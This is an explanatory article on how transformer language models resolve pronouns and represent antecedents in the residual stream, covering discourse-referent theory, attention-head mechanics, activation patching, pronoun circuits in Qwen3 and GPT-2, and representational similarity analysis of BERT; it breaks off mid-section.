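# How Transformers Represent Anaphora and Referents in the Residual Stream

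## Anaphora, referents and the residual stream

In the sentence "Mary phoned her sister because she was lonely", the word "she" can refer to Mary or to her sister. This dependence on an earlier expression is called anaphora. Readers usually handle it without noticing, and transformer language models, the neural networks behind systems like ChatGPT, have to handle it too. A model stores what it has computed about a word in a long list of numbers at that word's position, so the numbers at "she", or soon after it, should indicate who was lonely. Finding out how that information gets there and what form it takes involves both linguistics and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

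An anaphor is an expression whose interpretation depends on an earlier expression, called its antecedent. Here "she" is an anaphor, and its antecedent is "Mary" on one reading and "her sister" on the other. The referent is the entity an expression stands for, in this case a woman rather than a word. Expressions corefer when they have the same referent, and each occurrence of an expression that refers to an entity is a mention of it. If Mary was the lonely one, the sentence contains three mentions of her: "Mary", "she" and "her", which is also an anaphor.

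These definitions are rough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* gives the example "John is down by the bank of the river", in which the interpretation of "bank" depends on "river", but "bank" isn't an anaphor. It also gives examples of anaphora that the definitions exclude. In "Every male lawyer believes he is smart", "he" is an anaphor with no particular referent, and it works like a variable in logic. Sometimes the antecedent comes second, as in "If she doesn't show up soon, Jane will be disqualified", which linguists call cataphora. The simple case, in which a pronoun takes its referent from an earlier name or description, matters most here.

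An entity is also distinct from the way a speaker describes it. The logician Gottlob Frege illustrated this in 1892 with the phrases "the morning star" and "the evening star". Both have the same reference, the planet Venus, but each has its own sense, or way of presenting the planet. That is why "the morning star is the evening star" is informative and "the morning star is the morning star" isn't. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, applies the distinction to language models. Suppose the sister's name is Ruth. Then "Ruth", "her sister" and "the woman Mary phoned" have one referent and three senses, while "she" has hardly any sense of its own beyond "female". A model that represents only "sister" at the pronoun has represented part of a description but not which woman it refers to, which matters most when Mary has two sisters.

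### File cards

In *Discourse Referents*, Karttunen (1969) imagined a machine that reads a text in order to answer questions about it. The machine would have to keep a record for every individual in the text and recognise when a new one is introduced. An indefinite phrase such as "a car" establishes a discourse referent if and only if it justifies a later pronoun or definite phrase that corefers with it. "Bill has a car" establishes one, since "It is black" can follow, but "Bill doesn't have a car" does not. The referent need not exist in the real world, so "Bill saw a unicorn" can be followed by a sentence about the unicorn's mane. A discourse referent is therefore a stand-in within a record of a text, and a model that has only processed text can have no other kind of referent.

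Irene Heim built a full semantic theory on the idea in 1982, with a file card for each discourse referent. *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse* (Fraurud, 1990) quotes her rule that an indefinite phrase starts a new card and a definite one makes the reader "update a suitable old card". If the phone-call sentence opens a text, card 1 is for Mary, card 2 is for the sister of the person on card 1, and both cards record the call. "She" gets no new card, so the reader has to choose which card to write "was lonely" on.

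"Her sister" is a definite phrase, but it has opened a new card. Heim allowed for this as a repair, in which the reader adds the missing card to the file. Fraurud found that most definites need this repair. In about 10,000 words of Swedish non-fiction, only 36 percent of the nouns with a definite ending referred back to anything earlier in the text. Indefinite phrases open new cards under Heim's rule, but only about 9 percent of them introduced something that the text mentioned again. A reader who follows the rule therefore opens many cards, goes back to few of them, and can't tell in advance which ones.

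Why bother with cards, when one could just remember the facts? The notation in *Dynamic Contexts*, a technical note on Heim's theory, gives a neat answer. One way to store what the first half of the sentence conveys is as the set of possible worlds in which it holds:

W = { w : in w, Mary phoned a sister of hers }

Heim's file is a set of pairs. Each pair has a world w and an assignment f, which matches card numbers to individuals:

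F = { ⟨f, w⟩ : in w, f(1) is Mary, f(2) is a sister of f(1), and f(1) phoned f(2) }

W records the facts but not the cards, so there is no card to add "she was lonely" to. With F, we can keep either only the pairs in which f(1) is lonely in w or only those in which f(2) is. The numbers 1 and 2 only need to be different from each other, so swapping them throughout the file doesn't change which worlds it describes.

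Language models aren't programmed with such a file, so whether they behave as if they had one has to be tested. Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on Karttunen's examples. They measured the probability each model assigned to a continuation such as "It has a red collar", relative to a neutral one such as "It is not a big deal", after "John owns a dog" and after "John doesn't own a dog". With one indefinite phrase per text, this relative probability was higher in the right context on almost all items for three of the four contrasts, but the models were at chance on the fourth, "know" against "doubt". With two phrases, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", their behaviour was no longer systematic. Both models are several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The method also measures only behaviour,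 and finding out what the models store requires examining their internals.

### The residual stream

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If h(l) is the vector at some position after layer l, then

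h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Each layer adds the attention output first, and the MLP then works on the sum (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Current models also rescale the vector before each step. A state is the vector at one position after one layer. Because layers only add, the last state at a position is the original token vector plus everything the layers added there. A later layer can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite.

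The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 numbers per state. Llama 3 8B, which is often used in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, and GPT-3 has 96 layers and 12,288. If each word of the phone-call sentence is one token, Llama computes 256 states for it (eight positions times 32 layers), and any of them could contain some of the information about who was lonely.

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. What one head adds at position i is

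Σ a(i, j) · h(j) · W, summed over all positions j ≤ i

where the weights a(i, j) add up to 1 and W is a matrix the model learned in training. A head at "she" that puts nearly all its weight on "sister" thus adds something very close to h(sister) · W, which is a transformed version of the state at "sister" and not a copy. The transformation also loses a lot. W is the product of two thinner matrices, and in Llama 3 8B they squeeze 4,096 numbers through 128 before expanding them again. So a head carries over a slice of the antecedent's state, and it may write that slice into quite different directions from the ones it came from.

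### What the mask rules out

The condition j ≤ i in that sum is the causal mask. Models that generate text, known as decoders, have this mask because they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A decoder's heads at "she" can draw on "Mary" and "sister", but its heads at "sister" can't draw on any later token, including the pronoun. This holds at every layer, since each state that a head reads is itself built only from tokens up to its own position. The state at "sister" still changes from layer to layer, but at any given layer it is the same whether the sentence continues with "because she was lonely" or stops there.

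The same goes for the pronoun. Compare "Mary phoned her sister because she wanted some advice" with "Mary phoned her sister because she had left a message". The first "she" refers to Mary and the second almost certainly refers to the sister. But the two sentences are identical up to and including "she", so a decoder's states at "she" are identical too, in all layers, and no method could tell them apart there. The model can only settle the referent at "advice" or "message" or later. The state at "she" can hold an expectation, though. In "Mary thanked her sister because she had helped", the verb already makes the sister the more likely referent, since people mostly thank others for what those others did. With cataphora a decoder has even less to go on, because Jane has not yet been mentioned when it reaches "she".

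BERT is an encoder with no causal mask, so every position can draw on every other. By its upper layers, the state at "she" can reflect "advice" or "message", and the state at "sister" can reflect the fact that a pronoun refers back to it. If these two states grow more alike, the change may have been in either one. In a decoder, both states still change with depth, but information can pass between them only from the antecedent to the pronoun. Applying a result about pronouns from one kind of model to the other therefore requires new evidence.

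### Measuring states and changing them

Two measures of closeness come up often. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u · v / (|u| |v|). It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance |u − v|, which depends on length as well as direction. If two states both double in length and keep their directions, their cosine stays the same but the distance between them doubles. A pronoun's state can therefore get closer to its antecedent's by one measure and farther away by the other.

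A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a property from a model's internal state, such as whether the antecedent is "Mary" or "sister". If the probe works on new sentences, the state contains that information in a form that is easy to extract. Paperno cautions that this doesn't show that the probed model uses the information.

Testing that requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and see whether the output changes. They might take the state at "she" from "Mary phoned her brother because she was lonely", where only Mary fits, and put it into a run on the same sentence with "sister" in place of "brother". If the model then names Mary more often when asked who was lonely, that state affects the answer. If the answer doesn't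 change, the result is less conclusive, because later positions can also use "Mary" and "sister" directly and may not need the pronoun.

Tools like these make Frege's distinction testable. Paperno describes an experiment with Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt on three models that take both images and text. The models had to say whether one coloured shape was to the left or right of another. The researchers varied the scene and its description separately, by swapping the shapes or reversing the question. They found one component of the models' states that tracked an object's position and another that tracked its role in the question, as the thing to locate or as the landmark. Shifting the position component reversed the model's judgement of where things were up to 75–94 percent of the time, far more often than random shifts did. The experiment used no pronouns and only four spatial relations, so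 it provides little direct evidence about anaphora. But it makes it reasonable to expect that a model can store facts about an entity separately from facts about its description.

### Three meanings of "toward its referent"

When people say that successive layers move a pronoun's state toward its referent, they can mean that the state at "she" becomes more similar to the state at the antecedent, that information about the antecedent becomes decodable from the state at "she", or that this state acquires an index, a mark that points to the right entity. The phrase can't be literally true, because the referent is a woman with a telephone, who has no coordinates in the model. The three changes can occur separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

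A toy example with four numbers per state shows that decodability differs from similarity. The state at "Mary" is (1, 0, 0, 0), the state at "sister" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the state at "she" is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is equally close to both. A head then reads information from "Mary" and writes it into the third slot, so "she" becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). If the head had read from "sister", it would have written into the fourth slot. A probe on the last two numbers can now identify the antecedent every time. But the cosine between "she" and "Mary" has fallen from 0.71 to 0.58, and the distance has risen from 1 to 1.41, so by both measures the pronoun has moved away from the word it now carries information about. This is ordinary, since heads transform the information they move.

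Cosine similarity can also be misleadingly high. If each of the original three states is given a fifth number, always 10, the cosine between "she" and "Mary" rises to 0.995, and so does the cosine between "she" and "sister", but there is still no indication of who was lonely. States in real models tend to cluster around a few shared directions (anisotropy), so a high similarity to the antecedent means little until it is compared with the similarity to the competitor.

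Decodable information can also reveal less than it seems to. A probe can decode "female" from "she" before the first layer, whichever woman the pronoun refers to. Even a probe that reliably decodes "sister" has found only part of the sense. If Mary phoned one sister about the other, "sister" fits both of them, so it doesn't determine which one the pronoun refers to.

An index would be closer to Heim's card number. It might encode only "second entity mentioned", and nothing about sisters or telephones. A probe for kinship would miss it, because the second entity need not be a relative in other texts. Later layers could still use the index to look up facts about that entity. The convincing test is to change the index and see whether the model attributes different facts to the entity. Paperno summarises experiments in which swapping the indices in "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo" leads the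 model to place Alice in Tokyo. If a pronoun and its antecedent shared an index, that might be all their vectors had in common, and it would be such a small component among thousands of dimensions that it would barely affect their cosine similarity.

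## How attention carries the antecedent to the pronoun

In "Mary phoned her brother because she was lonely", only Mary fits "she". Before the first layer, the state at "she" contains nothing specific to Mary, because it depends only on the word and its position. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything specific to Mary has to arrive through the attention heads. Chintam and colleagues (2023) used the same reasoning in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* to narrow their search for gender bias in GPT-2 small to its 144 heads.

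### One head, step by step

Every head has four matrices, which the model learns in training. Let p be the state at "she" and a the state at "Mary". The head multiplies p by the matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the state at each position up to and including "she" by W_K to get a key for that position. In Llama 3 8B a query or key has 128 numbers. The score of a position is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of 128:

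score of "Mary" = (W_Q p) · (W_K a) / √128

The head turns scores into weights with an operation called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the scores are 5 for "Mary", 3 for "her", 1 for "brother" and 0 for each of the other three words. The weights are 0.85 for "Mary", 0.12 for "her", 0.02 for "brother" and less than 0.01 for each of the rest. A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

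This calculation is the same for pronouns as for any other token. "Mary" scores highly if W_Q and W_K turn what p contains (perhaps "feminine, singular") and what a contains (perhaps "woman's name, subject") into vectors that point in similar directions.

The other two matrices, W_V and W_O, are the thin pair that determine what the head writes. W_V turns a into a short vector called a value, and the product M = W_O W_V does the job of W in the earlier formula. What the head adds to the state at "she" on account of "Mary" is

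w × M × a

where w is the weight, here 0.85. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, emphasise that the two halves of this process are separable. W_Q and W_K determine where information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine which information moves and how the head writes it. Two heads could have identical weights on every text and still write entirely different things about Mary.

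Heads could also write information about the antecedent into separate subspaces, sets of directions that don't interfere with each other. This is easy because each head works with so few dimensions. Later heads then apply their own matrices to the result. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) counts the possible paths in a transformer without MLPs. With H heads per layer, information can go through (H + 1)^ℓ different chains of matrices in ℓ layers, because at each layer it either passes through one of the heads or stays where it is. For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like the smallest GPT-2, that makes about 23 trillion chains. Most of them presumably carry almost no information, but there is no reason to expect the model to represent "Mary" the same way at "she" as at "Mary".

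### The same weight, different copies

Four dimensions are enough to see what M does. Let the pronoun's state be p = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the antecedent's a = (0, 1, 0, 0), and suppose the head puts all its weight on the antecedent, so that w = 1. The states start at right angles, with a cosine of 0 and a distance of √2. One possible M takes whatever is on the second axis and writes it on the third:

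M (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (0, 0, x₂, 0)

Then M × a = (0, 0, 1, 0), and the pronoun's new state is p + M × a = (1, 0, 1, 0). The antecedent can now be read from the third number, as in the earlier toy example, even though the new state's cosine with a is still 0 and its distance from a has increased to √3.

An M that copies without rotating and maps the second axis to itself gives (1, 1, 0, 0), and an M that copies with the sign reversed gives (1, −1, 0, 0).

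| What the head writes | New pronoun state | Cosine with a | Distance from a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| A copy on the third axis | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.73 |
| An unrotated copy | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A reversed copy | (1, −1, 0, 0) | −0.71 | 2.24 |

The three heads that write something have the same attention weights and make the antecedent equally easy to read, but only one of them makes the pronoun more similar to the antecedent. So similarity across layers depends on M and can't be predicted from a map of attention weights.

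Real models have heads that copy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the last position, a group called Name Mover Heads attends to names and copies them to the output. The S-Inhibition Heads change the Name Movers' queries so that they attend less to the repeated name, John. Some other heads write in the opposite direction from the Name Movers, much like the reversed copy in the table, and make the model less confident.

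*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) shows that name copying can be detected in the weights of these heads. A score computed from the weights alone had a correlation of 0.94 with how strongly the heads copied names in a test that forced them to attend to the name. Outside that test, how much they attend to the name depends on the context. Copying heads also contribute to pronoun tasks, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) finds two copying routes that compete.

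"Copying" here means that attending to "Mary" makes "Mary" more likely as the next word. Elhage and colleagues point out that the matrix that turns words into vectors at the start of a model need not be the inverse of the one that turns vectors into predictions at the end. A head can therefore copy names very well and still write something that looks little like the state at "Mary".

### Heads that find antecedents

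The first evidence about coreference came from attention weights. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested each attention head in BERT on texts, cut to 128 tokens, in which human annotators had marked the mentions of each entity. The test counted how often the word that a mention attended to most was one of its antecedents. One head in layer 5 was right for 65 percent of mentions and 64 percent of pronouns. Picking the nearest other mention was right for only 29 percent of pronouns, but a simple system of hand-written rules did better than the head, at 70 percent.

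That is impressive for a single head, since BERT was not trained on coreference. But BERT has no causal mask, so its head at a pronoun can also use words after the pronoun. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, found what looks like a counterpart in GPT-2 small, which does have a causal mask. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", one head at "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while at "He" it attends more to "doctor". The text does not give either person's gender, so the head appears to follow gender stereotypes. Vig used this example to illustrate a visualisation tool and did not measure how often the pattern occurs.

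Heads also connect expressions that don't corefer. In bridging, a phrase depends on an earlier one for its interpretation but refers to something else, as when a text mentions Poland and then "the economy", meaning Poland's economy. Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, examined 622 such cases in BERT. For each head, they calculated the share of the anaphor's attention that went to its antecedent. The share was largest in the higher layers, and a few heads in layers 5, 9, 11 and 12 had large shares fairly consistently. The share shrank as the two phrases got farther apart. The heads did well on closely associated pairs such as "house" and "basement", but badly where the link required more context or common sense.

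Bridging makes coreference heads harder to interpret. "Basement" can attend to "house" even though the two words refer to different things. A large attention weight from "she" to "Mary" therefore doesn't by itself show that the model represents them as the same person. It may mean only that the earlier word is relevant to the later one.

### What the weight leaves out

An attention map shows only w, one of the three factors in w × M × a. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of the whole product instead. This matters because a position with a high weight can contribute less than one with a low weight. For example, a position with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a position with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more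 than five times as long.

They tested this on BERT with 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Previous work had found that many heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator, a special token that marks the end of each paragraph. They found that these tokens contributed little. For the separator, the weight and the length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to multiply short vectors. This supports Clark and colleagues' idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to transfer. A head's weights must add up to 1, so even then they have to go to some token.

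Common words also contributed shorter vectors than rare ones, even though their weights were no smaller on average. Pronouns are among the most common words in English, so a given weight from "she" to an earlier "her" may contribute a shorter vector than the same weight to "Mary", although Kobayashi and colleagues didn't look at coreference specifically. Length also measures only how much a head writes, so a long vector could encode the person, her gender, or just the fact that a name occurred.

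Another problem is that by the middle layers, the state at a position contains information about more than its own word. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 4 and 6 pick up the gender of a name, according to an analysis in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The heads in layers 9 and 10 that produce "he" or "she" attend to the word "is", not to the name. An attention map of those later heads would suggest that the name had no effect, although its gender reached them through "is".

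Because of such relays, a small drop in accuracy after blocking attention can mean that the information took another route. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports an example in models that answer questions about images. When the question came last, preventing the answer's position from attending to it lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. The few tokens between the question and the answer had already picked up the question's content, and the answer's position could still attend to them. Wang and colleagues found a related effect when they disabled the Name Movers. Backup heads that normally do little took over the job.

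*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) stopped one head in Qwen3-14B from attending to an earlier mention and confirmed that the head's effect came from what it read there. The experiment did not show that the decision depended on which thing the mention named.

Clark and colleagues acknowledged evidence that one can often change attention weights substantially without changing a model's predictions. They presented the attention heads they identified as evidence of what BERT has learned, whether or not it uses them for a given task. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain predictions. For pronouns, the weights are best used to identify places to intervene.

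### Reflexive pronouns in GPT-2

Reflexives such as "themselves" are convenient for interventions because grammar largely fixes their antecedents. In "The consultants injured themselves", the pronoun has to refer to the consultants. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 small and medium the beginnings of such sentences, with a distracting noun added. They then compared the models' scores for "themselves" as the next word with those for "herself" or "himself".

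Their method, circuit probing, starts with a guess about an intermediate result the model computes, here whether the referent is singular or plural. It then searches a single attention or MLP block for a small set of neurons whose output separates into two groups, one for singular referents and one for plural. Finding such a set shows that the block can compute the distinction. The researchers then switched the set off to test whether the model relies on that distinction.

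In GPT-2 small, the clearest result came from the attention block in layer 6. Switching off the neurons that the search had found there made the model much worse at choosing the right reflexive, even in sentences with two distracting nouns, a type the search hadn't used. As a control, the researchers switched off five random sets of the same size from the rest of the block, which didn't hurt performance. GPT-2 medium gave broadly similar results for reflexives.

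This is causal evidence, which the BERT studies lack, but it concerns only grammatical number. A model that carries "plural" forward can choose "themselves" without any record of whether the plural noun was "consultants" or "officers". In GPT-2 small, layer 6 also mattered for agreement between subjects and verbs, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) similarly found that, in seven newer models, the units that respond to agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent are partly the same as those for subjects and verbs, or for determiners and nouns. The reflexive circuit may thus be mostly a circuit for agreement.

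### A circuit for plural pronouns

The most detailed account of how information about antecedents moves through a current type of decoder comes from Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*. They gave models an unfinished sentence:

When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at

A natural next word is "them", though "her" is possible. If "bike" replaces "sister", "them" becomes odd, because people don't wave at bikes. The researchers generated 300 sentence beginnings of each kind, all the same length in tokens, with the genders randomised. For the interventions, they kept only the plural examples where the model predicted the plural pronoun.

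They first checked that the models' preferences resemble people's. Psycholinguists have found that people more readily treat two things as a group when both are of the same kind and when "and" joins them. A regression on about 350 prompts modeled the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one. Compared with two names joined by "and", this difference was 0.86 lower for a name and an object, 0.20 lower for a name and a relative, and 0.67 lower for two names joined by "with".

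The main experiments were on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. The researchers patched activations from the "bike" version into the "sister" version, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of "them" fell. In ordinary activation patching, the change can affect all later components. The researchers also used path patching, which keeps later components at their original values and so measures only a component's direct effect on the output. Patching had a considerable effect only at the last word, "at", and at the word that differed between the versions.

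At the level of whole layers, the attention block in layer 23 was the only one with a direct effect. Within it, heads L23H12 and L23H13 mattered most. Dang and colleagues call them the Pronoun Selection heads and compare them to Name Movers. At the token "at", L23H12 attends mainly to "Mary" and "sister", and more to "sister". In the "bike" version, it attends to "Mary", the antecedent of the singular pronoun. The more a head attended to the second entity relative to the first, the more the model favoured the plural pronoun, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. However, the plots combine both kinds of sentence, so part of the correlation may only reflect the difference between the "sister" and "bike" versions.

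These heads could attend to "sister" but not to "bike" because of the query at "at" or because of the keys and values at the second entity. The researchers patched them separately. Replacing the query did not change the prediction, while replacing the keys and values sharply lowered the probability of "them". In terms of w × M × a, the important term is a, the state at "sister", which affects both the weight and the content. In the name task in GPT-2 small, by contrast, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing the query.

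This result is useful, but it doesn't show what the state at "sister" contains. The state might mark the sister as one of a pair, or it might encode only that she is a person. Patching in the keys and values of "bike" would remove either kind of information. Dang and colleagues also have sentences that change only "and" to "with". Repeating the test on those would be more informative, because the second noun would stay the same. The null result for queries also needs some caution, because two heads share each set of keys and values in Qwen3-1.7B. Changing one set therefore affects two heads, whereas changing one query affects only one.

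### Where the plural comes from

The researchers traced back from the values at "sister" and found influences from layers 15, 17, 19 and 21, the strongest from head L17H9. At the token "at", this head attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". When "bike" replaces "sister", its attention stops at "her". When "with" replaces "and", it attends to "Mary" and "with" but hardly at all to the second person. So the head attends to the whole phrase only when the phrase is a good antecedent for "them". Dang and colleagues call it the Plurality Formation head and suggest that it builds a representation of the group and passes that representation to the Pronoun Selection heads.

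This last step is hard to reconcile with the architecture. L17H9's output at "at" is added to the state at that position, but the values in question come from the state at "sister", an earlier position that this output cannot affect. From "at", L17H9 could influence where the layer 23 heads attend only through their queries, and patching the queries had no effect. L17H9 may well do something useful at "sister" too, but its attention pattern at "at" is not evidence of that. The evidence that L17H9 influences the outcome is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it does so.

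The remaining head, L13H6, comes closest to how a reader resolves a pronoun. It attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John". When the researchers added "them" to the end of the sentence, it attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", most strongly to "sister" and "and". They call it the Pronoun Interpretation head and hypothesise that it maps coreference by attending from each mention to earlier ones. Its effect on the probability difference was around 25 percent, and they don't think it plays a direct role in the prediction.

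The attention patterns also appeared with a second sentence template. Dang and colleagues report the circuit in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium as well, although for GPT-2 medium they show only Pronoun Selection and Plurality Formation heads. All three models are very small by current standards. The circuit is also incomplete, because changing the output of a late MLP strongly affects the probability of "them" and the researchers don't know what that MLP does. Conmy and colleagues found that MLPs mattered more for predicting a pronoun's gender than for completing a sentence with a name, so an account based only on attention heads probably misses a substantial part of the process. It is also uncertain whether these heads are specific to coreference.

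### Choosing a pronoun and interpreting one

The main task in these experiments is to predict a pronoun that hasn't appeared yet. When the model reaches "at", it has to choose the next word, and both "them" and "her" would be grammatical. When "them" is already in the text, the model has to work out who it refers to. Both tasks require finding suitable entities in the preceding text, but the model can choose "them" knowing only that there is a group to refer to, whereas to interpret "them" it has to know which group. That information has to be available at the pronoun or later, where the model can use it to answer questions about who did what.

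Only L13H6 bears directly on interpretation, and the evidence for its role there consists of attention weights. One could test what the head carries by taking its output at "them" in a sentence about Mary and her sister, putting it into a sentence about two other people, and asking the model who was waved at. The answers might be hard to use, though. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025), an earlier behavioural study by the same three researchers, found that models' answers about what a pronoun referred to and whether it was ambiguous depended heavily on how the question was phrased.

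## What a pronoun's state records about its antecedent

An attention map can show that a head at "she" attends to "Mary", but not what the state at "she" contains afterwards. A probe that predicts the antecedent from that state can partly show this. But the state could contain information about every noun in the sentence, so one probe could recover "Mary" from it and another could recover "sister". Both probes could succeed without showing which noun the state represents more strongly.

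Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to study brain activity, is better suited to that comparison and needs no training. Researchers measure the distances among many pronoun states and check which hypothesis best predicts the pattern.

### Patterns of distances

Three sentences are enough to show how RSA works:

- A: The doctor believes that the king loves him.
- B: The surgeon believes that the farmer loves him.
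- C: The sailor believes that the prince loves him.

In English, "him" can't refer to the subject of its own clause, so its antecedent in each sentence is the first noun. If the states at "him" mainly reflect the antecedent, the states in A and B should be close together, because doctors and surgeons are similar. If they mainly reflect the other noun, the states in A and C should be close together, because kings and princes are similar.

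The first step is to run the model and measure the distance between the states at "him" for every pair of sentences. The next is to calculate the distances that each hypothesis predicts, using word vectors that represent the meanings of the nouns. Here are some invented numbers:

| Pair | States at "him" | Predicted from antecedents | Predicted from other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
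| A and C | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The last step is to correlate each prediction with the observed distances. Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation, compares only their order. The antecedents predict the order exactly, so ρ is 1. For the other nouns, ρ is −0.5. Three pairs are far too few to draw any conclusion, but 200 sentences provide 19,900 pairs.

RSA never compares a pronoun's state directly with its antecedent's state, so it doesn't matter if a head writes the copied information into new directions. The pattern of similarities will survive as long as similar antecedents have similar effects on the pronouns' states.

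However, RSA can't separate two hypotheses that predict the same pattern. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) describes this problem in research on how models track characters' beliefs. In the stories used, the answer was always the first location mentioned for a false belief and the second for a true belief. The pattern for true against false beliefs therefore correlated at 0.996 or higher with the pattern for position in the text, so any data that fit one well also fit the other. Pronoun experiments have the same problem if the antecedent is always the first noun, as it is in the three sentences above.

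### "Himself" and "him" in BERT

Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, avoided this problem by using two constructions:

- The person believes that the politician loves himself.
- The person believes that the politician loves him.

"Himself" has to refer to the politician and "him" can't, which leaves the person. They generated about 1,800 sentences of each kind and took the pronoun's state from the last layer of BERT-base. For the predictions they used GloVe, a set of word vectors that give each word the same 300 numbers in every context. One hypothesis represented each sentence by the vector for its pronoun joined to the vector for the antecedent. A second used the other noun in place of the antecedent, and a third used a random noun that didn't appear in the sentence. They then compared each hypothesis with BERT on 100 samples of 200 sentences, with these rank correlations:

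| Pronoun | Antecedent | Other noun | Absent noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive ("himself") | .717 | .696 | .663 |
| Ordinary ("him") | .726 | .715 | .691 |

The antecedent fits best in both rows. Distance can't explain this. If BERT's states simply reflected nearby words more strongly, "politician", the noun nearest the pronoun in both sentences, would have fit best both times. A general preference for the first noun can't explain it either, because the first noun would then have fit best in both rows.

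The antecedent's margins over the other noun are only .021 and .011, though. These aren't percentages of anything, since each hypothesis arbitrarily gives the noun half of the vector, and Lepori and McCoy interpret only the direction of the differences. All three hypotheses also include the pronoun's own vector, which probably explains why even an absent noun scores above .66. For reflexives, even the other noun beats the absent noun by .033, compared with .054 for the antecedent. So BERT's state at "himself" seems to reflect both people in the sentence, but the antecedent somewhat more.

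Lepori and McCoy report that the differences are statistically significant (p < .001), but their test treats the 100 samples as independent. Each sample contains 200 sentences drawn from the same set of about 1,800, so each sentence is used about 11 times and the samples overlap a good deal. The result is consistent across these sentences, but the p-value probably overstates the certainty.

Agreement in number or gender could also account for part of the margin. In a similar experiment on verbs and their subjects, Lepori and McCoy gave both nouns in a sentence the same number, so that "is" or "are" would not favour one of them. They don't mention doing this for pronouns. If some sentences mixed singular and plural nouns, or masculine and feminine ones, the antecedent would have agreed with the pronoun more often than the other noun did. The antecedent could then have fitted better even if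 BERT had recorded nothing more specific about it than its number or gender.

They also trained a logistic regression probe on the pronoun's state joined to the GloVe vector of one other word in the sentence, to predict whether that word was the antecedent. Its accuracy was about 87 percent, the same as answering "no" every time, and it found only 0.3 percent of the antecedents.

This failure says little about BERT. Logistic regression adds up a score for the word and a score for the pronoun's state:

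score = u · word + v · state + b

Within one sentence, the state is the same for every candidate word, so v · state changes all their scores by the same amount. The state therefore can't affect which word scores highest, even if it identifies the antecedent perfectly. To use it, the probe would have to multiply the state and the candidate's vector together in some way. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) cautions more generally that probing results depend on the structure of the probe as well as on the states.

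### Matching pronouns with earlier words

Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, used a probe that does multiply. They compared TransformerXL, a transformer that predicts the next word, with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward. Both were trained on the same Wikipedia text and are very small by today's standards, with 151 million parameters for TransformerXL and 126 million for the LSTM. Like current decoders, neither has access to later words.

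The test material was a corpus in which annotators had marked coreferring mentions. For each pronoun, the probe had to pick out a word from an earlier mention of the same entity among the preceding 60 tokens. It first transformed every state h in the same way:

o = ReLU(W h + b)

The probe transformed each state using learned parameters W and b and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It scored each earlier token by taking the dot product of that token's transformed state with the pronoun's, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities.

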